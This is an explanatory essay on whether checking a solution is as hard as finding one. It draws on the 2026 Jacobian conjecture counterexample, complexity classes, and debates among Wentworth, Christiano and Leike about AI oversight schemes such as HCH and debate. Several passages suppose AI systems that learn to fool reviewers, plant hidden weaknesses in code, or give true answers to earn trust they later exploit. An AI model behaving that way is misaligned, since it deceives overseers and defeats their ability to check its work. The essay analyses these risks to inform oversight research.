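# Finding the flaw in a proposed solution: when checking is as hard as solving

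## Proposing a solution, finding a flaw in it and confirming the flaw

Most people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. They can follow proofs they would never have discovered and judge meals they could not have cooked. Several plans for keeping capable AI systems under human control rely on this expectation, with people giving an AI system work they could not do themselves and then checking the results. Opponents reply that evaluating a proposal means looking for counterexamples, failure modes and hidden errors, which may take as much insight as producing the proposal did. Mathematicians, cryptographers, programmers and journal referees face the same problem when they have to decide whether something is sound after looking for faults and finding none.

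Part of the disagreement comes from the word "checking", which covers several activities. Suppose a programmer writes a short program that should return the median of a list of numbers. Writing it is generation, and the program is a candidate, a proposed solution not yet known to be right or wrong. A colleague then reads it for mistakes, without knowing whether there are any or where they might be. This is a flaw search. She notices that the program always picks a single element of the sorted list, so she expects errors on lists of even length. She confirms the flaw by running the program on 1, 2, 3, 4 and getting 3 instead of 2.5. Someone who cannot program could have run this test if she had told him which list to try.

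If she finds no flaw, she still has to decide whether to use the program. This is usually the decision that matters in practice, and if she uses the program, she accepts it because no flaw turned up. That is weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw, since a program that handles a thousand lists correctly may still fail on the next, whereas one failure is enough to show that it is wrong. Evaluation is the whole process of deciding whether to accept a candidate, so it includes both searching for flaws and confirming whatever the search reports. A flaw can be an input on which a program fails, an invalid step in a proof, a missing case, or a mismatch between what the candidate does and what somebody wanted from it.

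People often disagree about how hard checking is because some mean confirming a flaw and others mean finding one. A recent episode in mathematics shows how much harder finding a flaw can be than confirming it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in a few numbers and returns just as many, each computed from the inputs by addition and multiplication. With one variable, x ↦ 2x + 1 is such a map, and x ↦ (x − 1)/2 undoes it. The map x ↦ x² has no inverse because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so the output doesn't always determine the input.

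Calculus provides a test for this kind of trouble. For a map of three variables, the Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the three-by-three grid of partial derivatives (the rates at which each output changes with each input). At any point where it is not zero, the map has an inverse in some small region around that point. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse for the whole space, the determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

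On 20 July 2026 (still 19 July by American clocks) Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a three-variable map on the social network X that refutes it. The three outputs are

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 at every point. A refutation also needs two different inputs with the same output, and (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) are such a pair. At the first, xy is 0 and nearly every term vanishes. At the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2.

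| Output | Input (0, 0, −1/4) | Input (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1 · (−1/4) + 0 = −1/4 | (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| F₂ | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| F₃ | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both inputs go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three inputs, which no map can do.

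The determinant takes more work to check by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4) the rows of the grid are (0, 0, 1), (−3/4, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2, but the conjecture concerns maps whose determinant is constant everywhere. Checking this means multiplying out the general expression and seeing that everything except −2 cancels, which is routine. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the whole check "an extremely quick verification". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke the next morning others had already checked the result in Lean, a computer language in which a machine tests every step of a proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian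 Conjecture*, did the same in Isabelle, a similar system. Their proof covers the determinant, the three inputs and the absence of a polynomial inverse. It also covers every higher dimension, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

So confirming the flaw took minutes, and finding it took 87 years. Calendar time is a crude measure of difficulty, because mathematicians spent much of that period trying to prove the conjecture. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, and according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* each claimed proof turned out to contain a subtle error. (For any proof that covered three or more variables, Alpöge's map now guarantees an error somewhere, though it gives no hint of which step is the bad one.)

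Tao's count of equations is a better measure. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could be a polynomial of degree 18 in three variables, which has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. All of them have to be zero. Each of the map's three outputs is a polynomial of degree seven with at most 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to choose. Because the conditions far outnumber the free choices, Tao concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

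Alpöge had help finding the map. In the announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939*, he thanked "akhil" for asking about the problem and "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". Akhil is Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, and Fable is Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic had released in June. Ramos and colleagues describe the credit as one for "work leading to the map". Little more can safely be said, because in the days after the announcement Alpöge had not made public how he prompted the model or what it produced. Without that record, outsiders can't tell how many failed maps came before the good one, how Alpöge and the model divided the work, or how much work the search took.

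*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) then showed how a person could have found the map unaided. Van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985, and a former student pointed out to him that the third output of Alpöge's map factors, as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No output of an invertible polynomial map can factor, so he decided to start from a simple polynomial that factors and try to complete it to a map with constant determinant. He took x + x²y + x³z as the third output and assumed that the other two contain z only to the first power, so that the determinant contains no power of z higher than z². He set the coefficients of z² and z to zero, chose the simplest option wherever there were several, and solved for the remaining numbers. The resulting map has determinant −1/9, and rescaling the variables turns it into Alpöge's map.

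Every step is elementary algebra, and the derivation fills a few pages. Yet van den Essen writes that he at first thought a closely related construction was too much to hope for. This suggests that the difficulty was less the length of the derivation than the number of choices it required, with nothing to indicate the right one each time. He already had the finished map when he made those choices, so his reconstruction doesn't prove that anyone would have made the same ones in, say, 1990.

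The search for the map can also be described in two ways, and the dispute about checking depends on both being correct. If Keller's conjecture is the candidate, the search was for a flaw, and so was part of evaluating something that already existed. If the problem is to "find a polynomial map that has constant determinant and no inverse", the same search was generation. At least in this case, then, searching for a flaw was as hard as producing a solution because it meant producing a solution to a problem that arose from the candidate.

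The conjecture is still open for two variables. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, cites a result by Moh that rules out counterexamples of degree 100 or less. Beyond degree 100, the main reason to believe the two-variable conjecture is that nobody has found a flaw in it. People who believed the three-variable version could give the same reason until July 2026.

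### Why people expect checking to be easier

In many everyday problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 characters on a keyboard has about 6.6 million billion possibilities, but a website needs only one short computation to accept or refuse a guess. A sudoku with 30 numbers filled in has 51 empty cells, and there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them if one ignores the rules. Checking a completed grid only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

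Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this precise. It counts a procedure as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a sudoku has a solution, with grids of any size allowed, is in NP because the completed grid serves as a certificate. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given a certificate.

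The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, whenever a computer can quickly confirm a yes-answer, it can also find the answer quickly. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

If they are right, checking is easier than solving in one exact sense. But NP covers less than the everyday expectation does, because it requires certificates only for yes-answers. When a sudoku has no solution, no completed grid can show this, and the solver may have to work through a great many possibilities to be sure. Evaluating a solution often raises the same problem. A list on which a program fails is a short certificate that the program is flawed, but in general there is no comparable evidence that a program is right on every list. For some questions about programs, such as whether an arbitrary one ever stops running, no general method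 of deciding exists. The gap between P and NP, if there is one, therefore separates finding a flaw from confirming it, just as it separates solving a sudoku from checking a completed one.

This is hard to see with passwords and sudoku because their rules are few and complete. Finding no flaw in the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a sudoku grid proves that none exists. The conjecture was a claim about infinitely many maps, and it came with no such list of things to check.

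### Small steps and an opaque proposer

The question is pressing in work on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be broken down into small tasks, each of which can be done by someone who sees little of the whole. This could help with AI oversight because people can inspect small, explicit steps, but not intuition or the inner workings of a large neural network.

The research organisation Ought worked on this idea, drawing largely on proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a worker who has 15 minutes for a task and may pass sub-questions to other workers, who have the same time limit and may do the same. To calculate 351 × 5019, for example, the first worker might ask one person for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, receive 1,505,700 and 255,969, and add them to get 1,761,669. If the number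 of workers is unlimited, the result is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition is deliberately recursive, because HCH is an idealised tree of people who answer a question by consulting further copies of the same arrangement.

Much thinking doesn't split into small steps as neatly as multiplication does. Mathematicians, for example, use judgement built up over long experience to choose which polynomial to try next, and they can seldom explain that judgement. A natural response is to separate proposing solutions from evaluating them. An opaque proposer, such as an expert's intuition or a trained model that nobody can see into, produces the candidates. Many small explicit steps, arranged as in HCH, then evaluate them. Nobody has to trust or understand the proposer, because the evaluation will reject whatever is wrong.

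That arrangement requires evaluation to be easier than generation, and specifically to split into small steps even where generation does not. The general claim that evaluation is easier than generation has prominent defenders, including Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If finding flaws requires the same unexplained leaps as generation, small steps cannot do it, and the designers would need a second opaque proposer inside the evaluator to suggest flaws.

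Ought raises the related difficulty that every worker in the tree may act sensibly on the little she sees while the whole computation goes wrong without anyone being in a position to notice. One remedy is to let workers search a record of the entire tree for what went wrong. Ought concedes that this may be hard for the same reasons that solving complex problems in small pieces is hard, so the tree might already need the ability that the remedy is meant to give it.

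Such a tree could easily confirm the flaw in the Jacobian conjecture but might not be able to find it. Given Alpöge's map, a few dozen workers who had never heard of the conjecture could confirm the refutation by each doing one or two multiplications. If someone had given them only the conjecture in 2025 and asked whether to accept it, they would have had to find the map themselves.

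## The view that evaluating a solution is a search as hard as producing it

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, argues that most things people have to judge are more like Keller's conjecture than like a completed sudoku. He says checking feels easy because people think of things that are easy to check, and that this will mislead them badly when they hand difficult research to AI systems.

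"Evaluating a solution is as hard as producing it" can mean several things. Evaluation may take enough work that nobody can take it for granted. It may take as much work as generation, in which case delegating saves nothing. Or it may take the same insight, in which case a person who could not have produced the solution cannot judge it either. A task can take a lot of work but little insight, or the reverse. Trying all 10,000 codes of a bicycle lock is tedious and takes no insight, while the right person may spot the fatal flaw in a business plan in a minute and everyone else may never see it. Christiano made a similar distinction in the discussion below Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objecting that recognising a good idea can be far from trivial and still be much easier than having it.

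### Writing a program that halts

Many people are confident that checking is easier than solving because they believe P and NP differ. Wentworth points out that this belief covers only problems in NP, whose yes-answers are by definition quick to check.

He contrasts this with a problem where checking is harder than solving. The task is to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, and a single line that prints "hello" will do. The matching evaluation task is to decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is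 wrong either way.

Even very short programs can be hard to judge. A program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture since 1742.

The example proves less than it seems to, because the writer can choose the simplest program she can think of, while the evaluator has to handle any program someone might send her. Defenders of easy checking answer that she can reject whatever she can't follow, just as someone who ordered a tall pile of sand can ask for a taller one instead of measuring a borderline case. When Christiano pressed this objection, Wentworth instead emphasized that the evaluator has to cover every possible input, and that an adversary may be choosing the inputs. That difficulty arises even with a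 single candidate, because an evaluator who has rejected all the obscure programs still has to decide whether the one she kept works on every input.

Producers may also know something about a candidate that evaluators can't easily recover. Anyone can multiply the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 and asked whether it is the product of exactly two primes might try dividing it by each prime in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to tell whether the result is the product of exactly two primes. Evaluation then takes far more computation than generation, until the producer reveals the two primes.

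### When every case counts

People usually want a solution to work in every case, even though they seldom say so. A login page is secure if no input lets a stranger in, and a contract is sound if no reading of it lets the other party escape its obligations. Wentworth's argument is strongest for proposed solutions like these, and complexity theory shows how far it holds.

A candidate solution x is correct if φ(x, y) holds for every case y, where φ(x, y) is the statement that x does what it should in case y. A flaw is a case where φ(x, y) fails. If every case is short enough to write down and we can test φ(x, y) quickly, any flaw is a certificate that x is incorrect. The question "is x correct?" is therefore in coNP, the counterpart of NP that consists of yes-or-no problems whose no-answers have such certificates.

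Some problems in coNP are easy, but testing x is, in general, coNP-complete. This means that one can quickly translate every other problem in coNP into it, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them. To see why, let x be a logical formula such as "(a and b) or not-a or not-b", let y assign true or false to each letter, and let φ(x, y) be the statement that the formula is true under that assignment. This formula counts as correct because it is true under all four assignments to a and b. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is true under every assignment is a standard coNP-complete problem. A fast general method for evaluating candidates would solve it, and P would equal NP.

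A more familiar example is a delivery company whose plan includes rules for diverting vans when roads are closed. Any of 40 roads may be closed on a given morning, and the plan is good if every delivery arrives on time whichever roads are closed. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that simulates a million of them a second needs almost 13 days. A plan that works with all 40 roads closed may still fail with fewer closed, because the diversions interact. Closing roads 7 and 19 may send so many vans over one bridge that some arrive late, while also closing road 33 may send a few of them another way and prevent the delay. With 80 roads there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations, and the same computer would need 38 billion years. Yet if a driver reports that the plan fails when roads 7 and 19 are closed, a single simulation can confirm it.

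These figures assume an evaluator who tries every combination, and completeness also concerns the worst case. Many plans have a structure that lets a clever evaluator skip most combinations, but the theory gives no estimate of how often this happens.

Geometry has a coNP-complete problem that arose independently of work on plans or programs. A polytope is a solid with flat sides, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. One can describe it by its sides, as a list of inequalities that all its points satisfy, or by its corners. Suppose a program has turned a list of sides into a list of corners, and someone has to check the result. She can easily confirm that every listed corner belongs to the solid by putting its coordinates into each inequality. Confirming that no corner is missing is much harder. For the square with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, the list (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) passes the easy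 test but leaves out (1, 1). Once someone names the missing corner, anyone can confirm the flaw with the line x + y = 1.5, which separates (1, 1) from all the listed corners.

Deciding whether an arbitrary list of points accounts for the whole solid defined by a list of inequalities is coNP-complete. Whether this is still true when all the points have already passed the easy test is a well-known open problem. For this version, evaluation provably can't be much faster than generation. Suppose someone had a fast evaluator that answers only whether a list of corners is complete. She could use it to check whether the list contains every corner on each side of the solid. If a side has a missing corner, she checks the smaller faces within it and follows those with missing corners until she reaches a single point. She adds that point to the list and starts again. Each round yields a new corner,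 so she could produce the whole list quickly, if "quickly" allows for the length of the list.

Evaluating a solution is as hard as producing one for some problems, but for plans that have to work in every case, the theory suggests that producing one is harder. In their outline of a seminar on such problems, Brotcorne, Buchheim and den Hertog give the example of a production plan that has to perform reasonably well under all possible electricity prices over the coming two years. Evaluating one plan means looking for a price scenario in which it performs badly. To decide whether a good plan exists, one has to ask whether there is a plan x such that φ(x, y) holds for every price scenario y, where φ(x, y) means that x performs reasonably well under y. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and which most theorists believe is larger than either. If they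 are right, finding a good plan would in general still be hard even for someone who could instantly find the flaws in any given plan. A delivery company with 1,000 possible plans might need 13 days to simulate one in full and up to 35 years to simulate them all, although it could stop simulating a bad plan at its first failure.

The "for all" in the word "good" therefore strongly supports the claim that evaluation can take a lot of work. Whether it takes more work than generation depends on the task. A producer who is free to pick an easy candidate, such as the program that prints "hello", may have far less to do than the evaluator, but one who has to meet someone else's demanding requirement usually has the harder job.

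### Work that looks good

Wentworth argues that everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is because people choose what to delegate, and problems with clear tests are the easiest to hand over and the most profitable to solve for others. Engineers also arrange their work to avoid problems without such tests. For example, many websites don't accept raw HTML (the code web pages are written in) from users, because ruling out every harmful piece of it is difficult. Instead, they offer a simpler notation that can't express anything harmful.

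Ordinary purchases may be less well checked than buyers suppose. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that close research into almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, would turn up defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He never noticed them, so they didn't affect what he bought, and the makers had no reason to fix them. Someone who places a screen badly, for instance, adjusts her neck without thinking and hours later can't tell why it hurts.

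Wentworth tested one such case. A single-hose portable air conditioner blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. A second hose lets the machine draw the air it blows out directly from outdoors. Wentworth predicted publicly that adding one would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. He then fitted a cardboard hose. According to his *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. Christiano had predicted between 33% and 43%.

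Both were wrong partly because the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off, so much of what Wentworth measured had nothing to do with the machine. Compared with the room's temperature when the machine was off, its high setting cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. Wentworth chose this analysis after seeing the results, so he told readers to be suspicious of it. If it is right, makers are leaving out a part that costs at most $20 and would double the performance of a machine that sells for $300 to $500. One commenter who had designed consumer products thought buyers might have good reasons to prefer the cheaper kind, since shops sell both.

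The episode supports the claim that evaluation is hard. Most buyers had presumably not noticed the problem, and a careful tester who knew what he was looking for still picked a measure that failed to capture it. But his test took thermometers and some cardboard, much less than it takes to design an air conditioner. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to the whole list of household goods. He wrote that their hidden defects would matter to the comparison only if making better versions from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws.

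Wentworth's practical conclusion can survive this objection. He replied to another critic that if an AI system has even one property that people need for their survival and find hard to verify, they can't safely outsource making such systems safe. For him it is enough that evaluation is hard and that a single missed flaw may be fatal, even if generating a solution would be harder.

How hard evaluation is compared with production also depends on how many flaws the evaluator may miss. Wentworth argued that referees find it easier to review papers than to write them because nobody expects them to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he thought, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. His reply seems right about the comparison, which only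 makes sense if both tasks are held to the same standard. But it doesn't help people who have to accept a plan when a mistake would be disastrous.

Evaluation also gets harder when producers aim to pass it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Leike proposed building an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help with the rest of the problem. Wentworth replied that training a system to write proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. He argued that only some of the possible ten-page documents a given reviewer would accept as good proposals really are good. Because being good is a complicated further condition, he expects exponentially fewer documents to meet it. In another commenter's illustration, if 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a promising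 document picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to proposals by human researchers, and that it gives the same pessimistic answer for skilled and unskilled reviewers unless they are almost perfect. But nobody writes proposals by picking documents at random. Wentworth replied that a human author can see how she arrived at her proposal, and so has reason to trust the process as well as the result. An AI system's way of thinking may be very different from ours, which could make a convincing account of its reasoning easier to fake. This exchange suggests that the counting argument is a reason to distrust appearances when one knows nothing else about where a candidate came from, but the argument doesn't show how hard the flaw would be to find.

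Deliberate concealment is Wentworth's strongest consideration for the claim that evaluation is as hard as generation. A producer who wants to plant a weakness in a program needs only one good hiding place, but the evaluator has to look everywhere, and the evaluator's work grows with the producer's ingenuity. This concerns finding the weakness, however, and Christiano replied that people can quite easily confirm a weakness in code once someone has pointed it out. If so, a critic as capable as the producer could do the searching for them, as in proposals for AI debate. Wentworth doubted this too, citing the unreliability of juries.

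### Knowing what to look for

The most ambitious claim is that evaluating a solution takes the same insight as generating it. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, compares people who delegate alignment research to the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know what he needs, what is possible or which failures to look for. He can't tell a competent expert from an impostor, and he doesn't notice when the work goes wrong, so he can't improve by trying again. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes a similar problem with questions such as which causes to support, where the results may take years to appear and the person asking can't check all of the expert's reasoning.

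Wentworth's remedy is for the client to become an expert too. He adds that even partial knowledge usually helps, which qualifies the claim about insight, since a client who knows half as much as the expert may catch many of the errors. A reviewer of the post objected that understanding an idea is generally easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved a hard problem could never convince others that the solution was right, and argument among experts would be useless.

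The computer engineer Wei Dai thought that people were, if anything, too easy to convince, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. His main example was AES, an encryption standard that experts widely regard as secure. To recognise a secure cipher, cryptographers first had to discover the attacks it must withstand. One is differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker studies how small changes in a message affect the encrypted text. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps 10% of the effort that had gone into acquiring this knowledge. He added that nobody can yet prove AES is secure, and that finding a secure cipher would be trivial compared with working out how to recognise one with certainty.

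The 10% is an offhand estimate, and it depends on how one counts the work. Cryptographers use their knowledge of attacks both to design ciphers and to evaluate them, so the effort of learning it could count towards either activity. They also need to learn it only once to evaluate many ciphers. The example does suggest that in some fields most of the insight lies in knowing what can go wrong, and that designers and evaluators both need that knowledge. Christiano still thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than producing one.

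Alex Zhu asked whether HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting one another, could keep up with an AI system that reasoned like the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose insight was famously out of others' reach. Christiano hoped that HCH would have a property he calls ascription universality. His *Towards formalizing universality* explains that a question-answering system with this property is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Zhu could see no reason why small verbal steps should reproduce intuitions like Ramanujan's, though he granted that such steps are enough to verify the results.

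A well-known story about Ramanujan fits this division. A friend read him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, in which the house numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that gives every solution, for streets of any length. The answer to the puzzle is house 204 in a street of 288. Anyone can confirm this by adding the numbers from 1 to 203 and those from 205 to 288, since both sums are 20,706. Confirming that no other street in the range works requires going through 451 street lengths, which is tedious but takes no special skill.

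Replies to Zhu made the insight look less magical. The puzzle reduces to Pell's equation, which Ramanujan knew well and which is usually solved with continued fractions. Bruce Berndt, an American mathematician who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan worked out every step.

Berndt's own work is better evidence of how hard checking is. Ramanujan's notebooks contain few proofs, so Berndt had to find proofs to verify the results, which took him about two decades. He could do this without Ramanujan's intuition because the notebooks already contained the statements to prove. This counts against the claim that evaluation takes the same insight as generation, but the evaluation still took a lot of work.

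Judging the reasoner may take much more computation than judging its results. Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the Ramanujan-like system, work out why its methods succeed and then reproduce them. The computation required might grow faster than any fixed power of the system's size, whereas Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a small multiple of the original computation. Christiano answered that an evaluator may trust an intuition simply because it has worked before. He said the hard cases are those where a system gives true answers only to earn trust that it will later exploit, because its good record then hides that plan.

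Zhu concedes that small steps suffice for verification, but this also leaves open how anyone chooses the steps. As Shah noted when summarising a series of essays on factored cognition, a question may have a good decomposition that HCH cannot find. In debate, the AI debaters would supply the decomposition, but in HCH the workers must find it themselves.

An evaluator built like HCH would have this problem too, since it must first list what could be wrong. For the delivery plan, listing the combinations of open and closed roads is mechanical. One worker takes the mornings when road 1 is open and another takes those when it is closed, each divides her share the same way for road 2, and after 40 rounds every worker has a single combination to simulate. But someone had to draw up the list of 40 roads. If the plan fails because frost weakens a bridge, or because a customer has ordered fish and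 the vans have no refrigeration, the flaw is not among the 1.1 trillion combinations, and some worker has to think of it. It is hard to split the question "what could go wrong with this plan?" into useful parts without already having some idea of the answers.

Ought (2020) tested a decomposed evaluator on claims about texts. Judges looked at single steps of a claim tree, which sets out a claim and the steps that support it, and the procedure classified the claim as true only if judges found every step likely to be valid. This rule works well against an invalid step that is written down. But a missing case has no step of its own. At best, it is hidden in a step that says "these are all the cases", and the judge who checks that step has to do the original search for the flaw.

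Shah was less pessimistic than the essays he summarised, because he saw no reason to forbid brute force. Iterated amplification, a training method meant to approximate HCH, might after 99 rounds imitate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people. The tree could assign a million people to simulate each combination of 80 road closures, but it would still be far too small to find a counterexample to Keller's conjecture by trying everything. If each of the 360 coefficients that Tao counted could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try, and Alpöge's map wouldn't be among them because some of its coefficients are larger. Someone in the tree would have to think of a way to narrow the search, as van den Essen did.

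## The view that evaluation stays easier because hard-to-check solutions can be refused

People who delegate work don't have to accept whatever they receive. A delivery company can turn down a plan it can't test, and a programmer can refuse to install code she can't follow. Leike, Christiano and others who expect evaluation to stay easier than generation rely on this freedom. They grant that some solutions are extremely hard to judge, but they think enough good ones remain after an evaluator refuses those.

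### Why much work may be easier to judge than to do

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI, Leike argued that evaluating a solution is generally easier than producing one. He gave three examples. A sport is worth watching only if most spectators can tell who is ahead, though few could play as well. Buyers can compare smartphones, including how pleasant they are to hold, without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and if those judgements carried no information, companies that skipped them should have outcompeted the rest.

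He also estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%. Two committees can also agree on a paper whose main proof contains an error that neither noticed. So the experiment supports the claim that reviewers can quickly recognise work that other reviewers would like, but it doesn't measure how many flaws they catch.

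Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted dog picture. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, because buyers would need a laboratory to check. He also warns that solutions built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, he says, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

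In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He calls a task verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has worked on one such task, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

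Wei acknowledges that some tasks take as long to check as to solve, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but learning whether it is healthy would take years.

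When a problem has a single right answer, as the sum does, evaluation need never be much harder than generation, because the evaluator can solve the problem again and compare. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, made the same point about complete lists of solutions. The argument fails when there are many right answers. For example, writing her own program that halts doesn't help the evaluator determine whether the one she received does. Even when there is a single right answer, an evaluator who checks this way saves no work by delegating.

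Wei's remedy is to make checking easier by preparing for it beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a good set of test cases, anyone can check a program by running it. Somebody still has to think of the cases that matter and write the tests. That work is worthwhile when the same tests can check many candidate solutions, but it helps less with a single plan for a situation that won't come up again.

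Wei's law also gives a reason to expect that AI systems will be strongest at work people can check, which makes Leike's principle more plausible for the tasks people are likely to delegate first. Alignment research, which Leike most wants to delegate, is a doubtful case. Leike observes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress, so the field fails Wei's first condition.

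Christiano sees a massive gap between recognising and producing good work in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formally stated theorems. He expects a much smaller gap where work depends on complicated judgement and little on clever arguments, and he puts alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy in the first group of fields because they have robust definitions of the things they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano answered that people recognise robust definitions much more easily than they invent them.

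### Sending back what nobody can check

Christiano points out that someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall never has to decide whether 6.0000001 inches is enough. She can ask for more sand, and she can see at a glance that a 12-inch pile is tall enough.

The same policy works for programs. One program takes two whole numbers, a and b, and repeatedly replaces them with b and the remainder from dividing a by b, until the second number is zero. Starting from 252 and 105, it goes through (105, 42), (42, 21) and (21, 0). The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number falls every round and has to reach zero. Another program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, and nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number. An evaluator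 who wants a program that always halts can accept the first and refuse the second without deciding whether the second always halts.

Computer scientists build this option into tools that check programs. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a statement about it, such as "the result is always between 1 and 5", and answers "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it answers "true" only when the statement is true. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to nearly every question about what a program does. Their version of the theorem shows that no sound verifier can confirm every true statement about every program, unless the statements are trivial.

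Their main result supports Leike. They compare verifying a given statement about a program with program analysis, where a tool has to come up with the statement itself. Any analyser can be turned into an equally strong verifier by running it and checking whether its finding implies the given statement. A verifier can be turned into an equally strong analyser when there are finitely many possible statements, because one can try them all. With infinitely many, no general method turns reasonable verifiers into equally strong analysers. In this sense, producing a correct statement about a program is harder than checking one.

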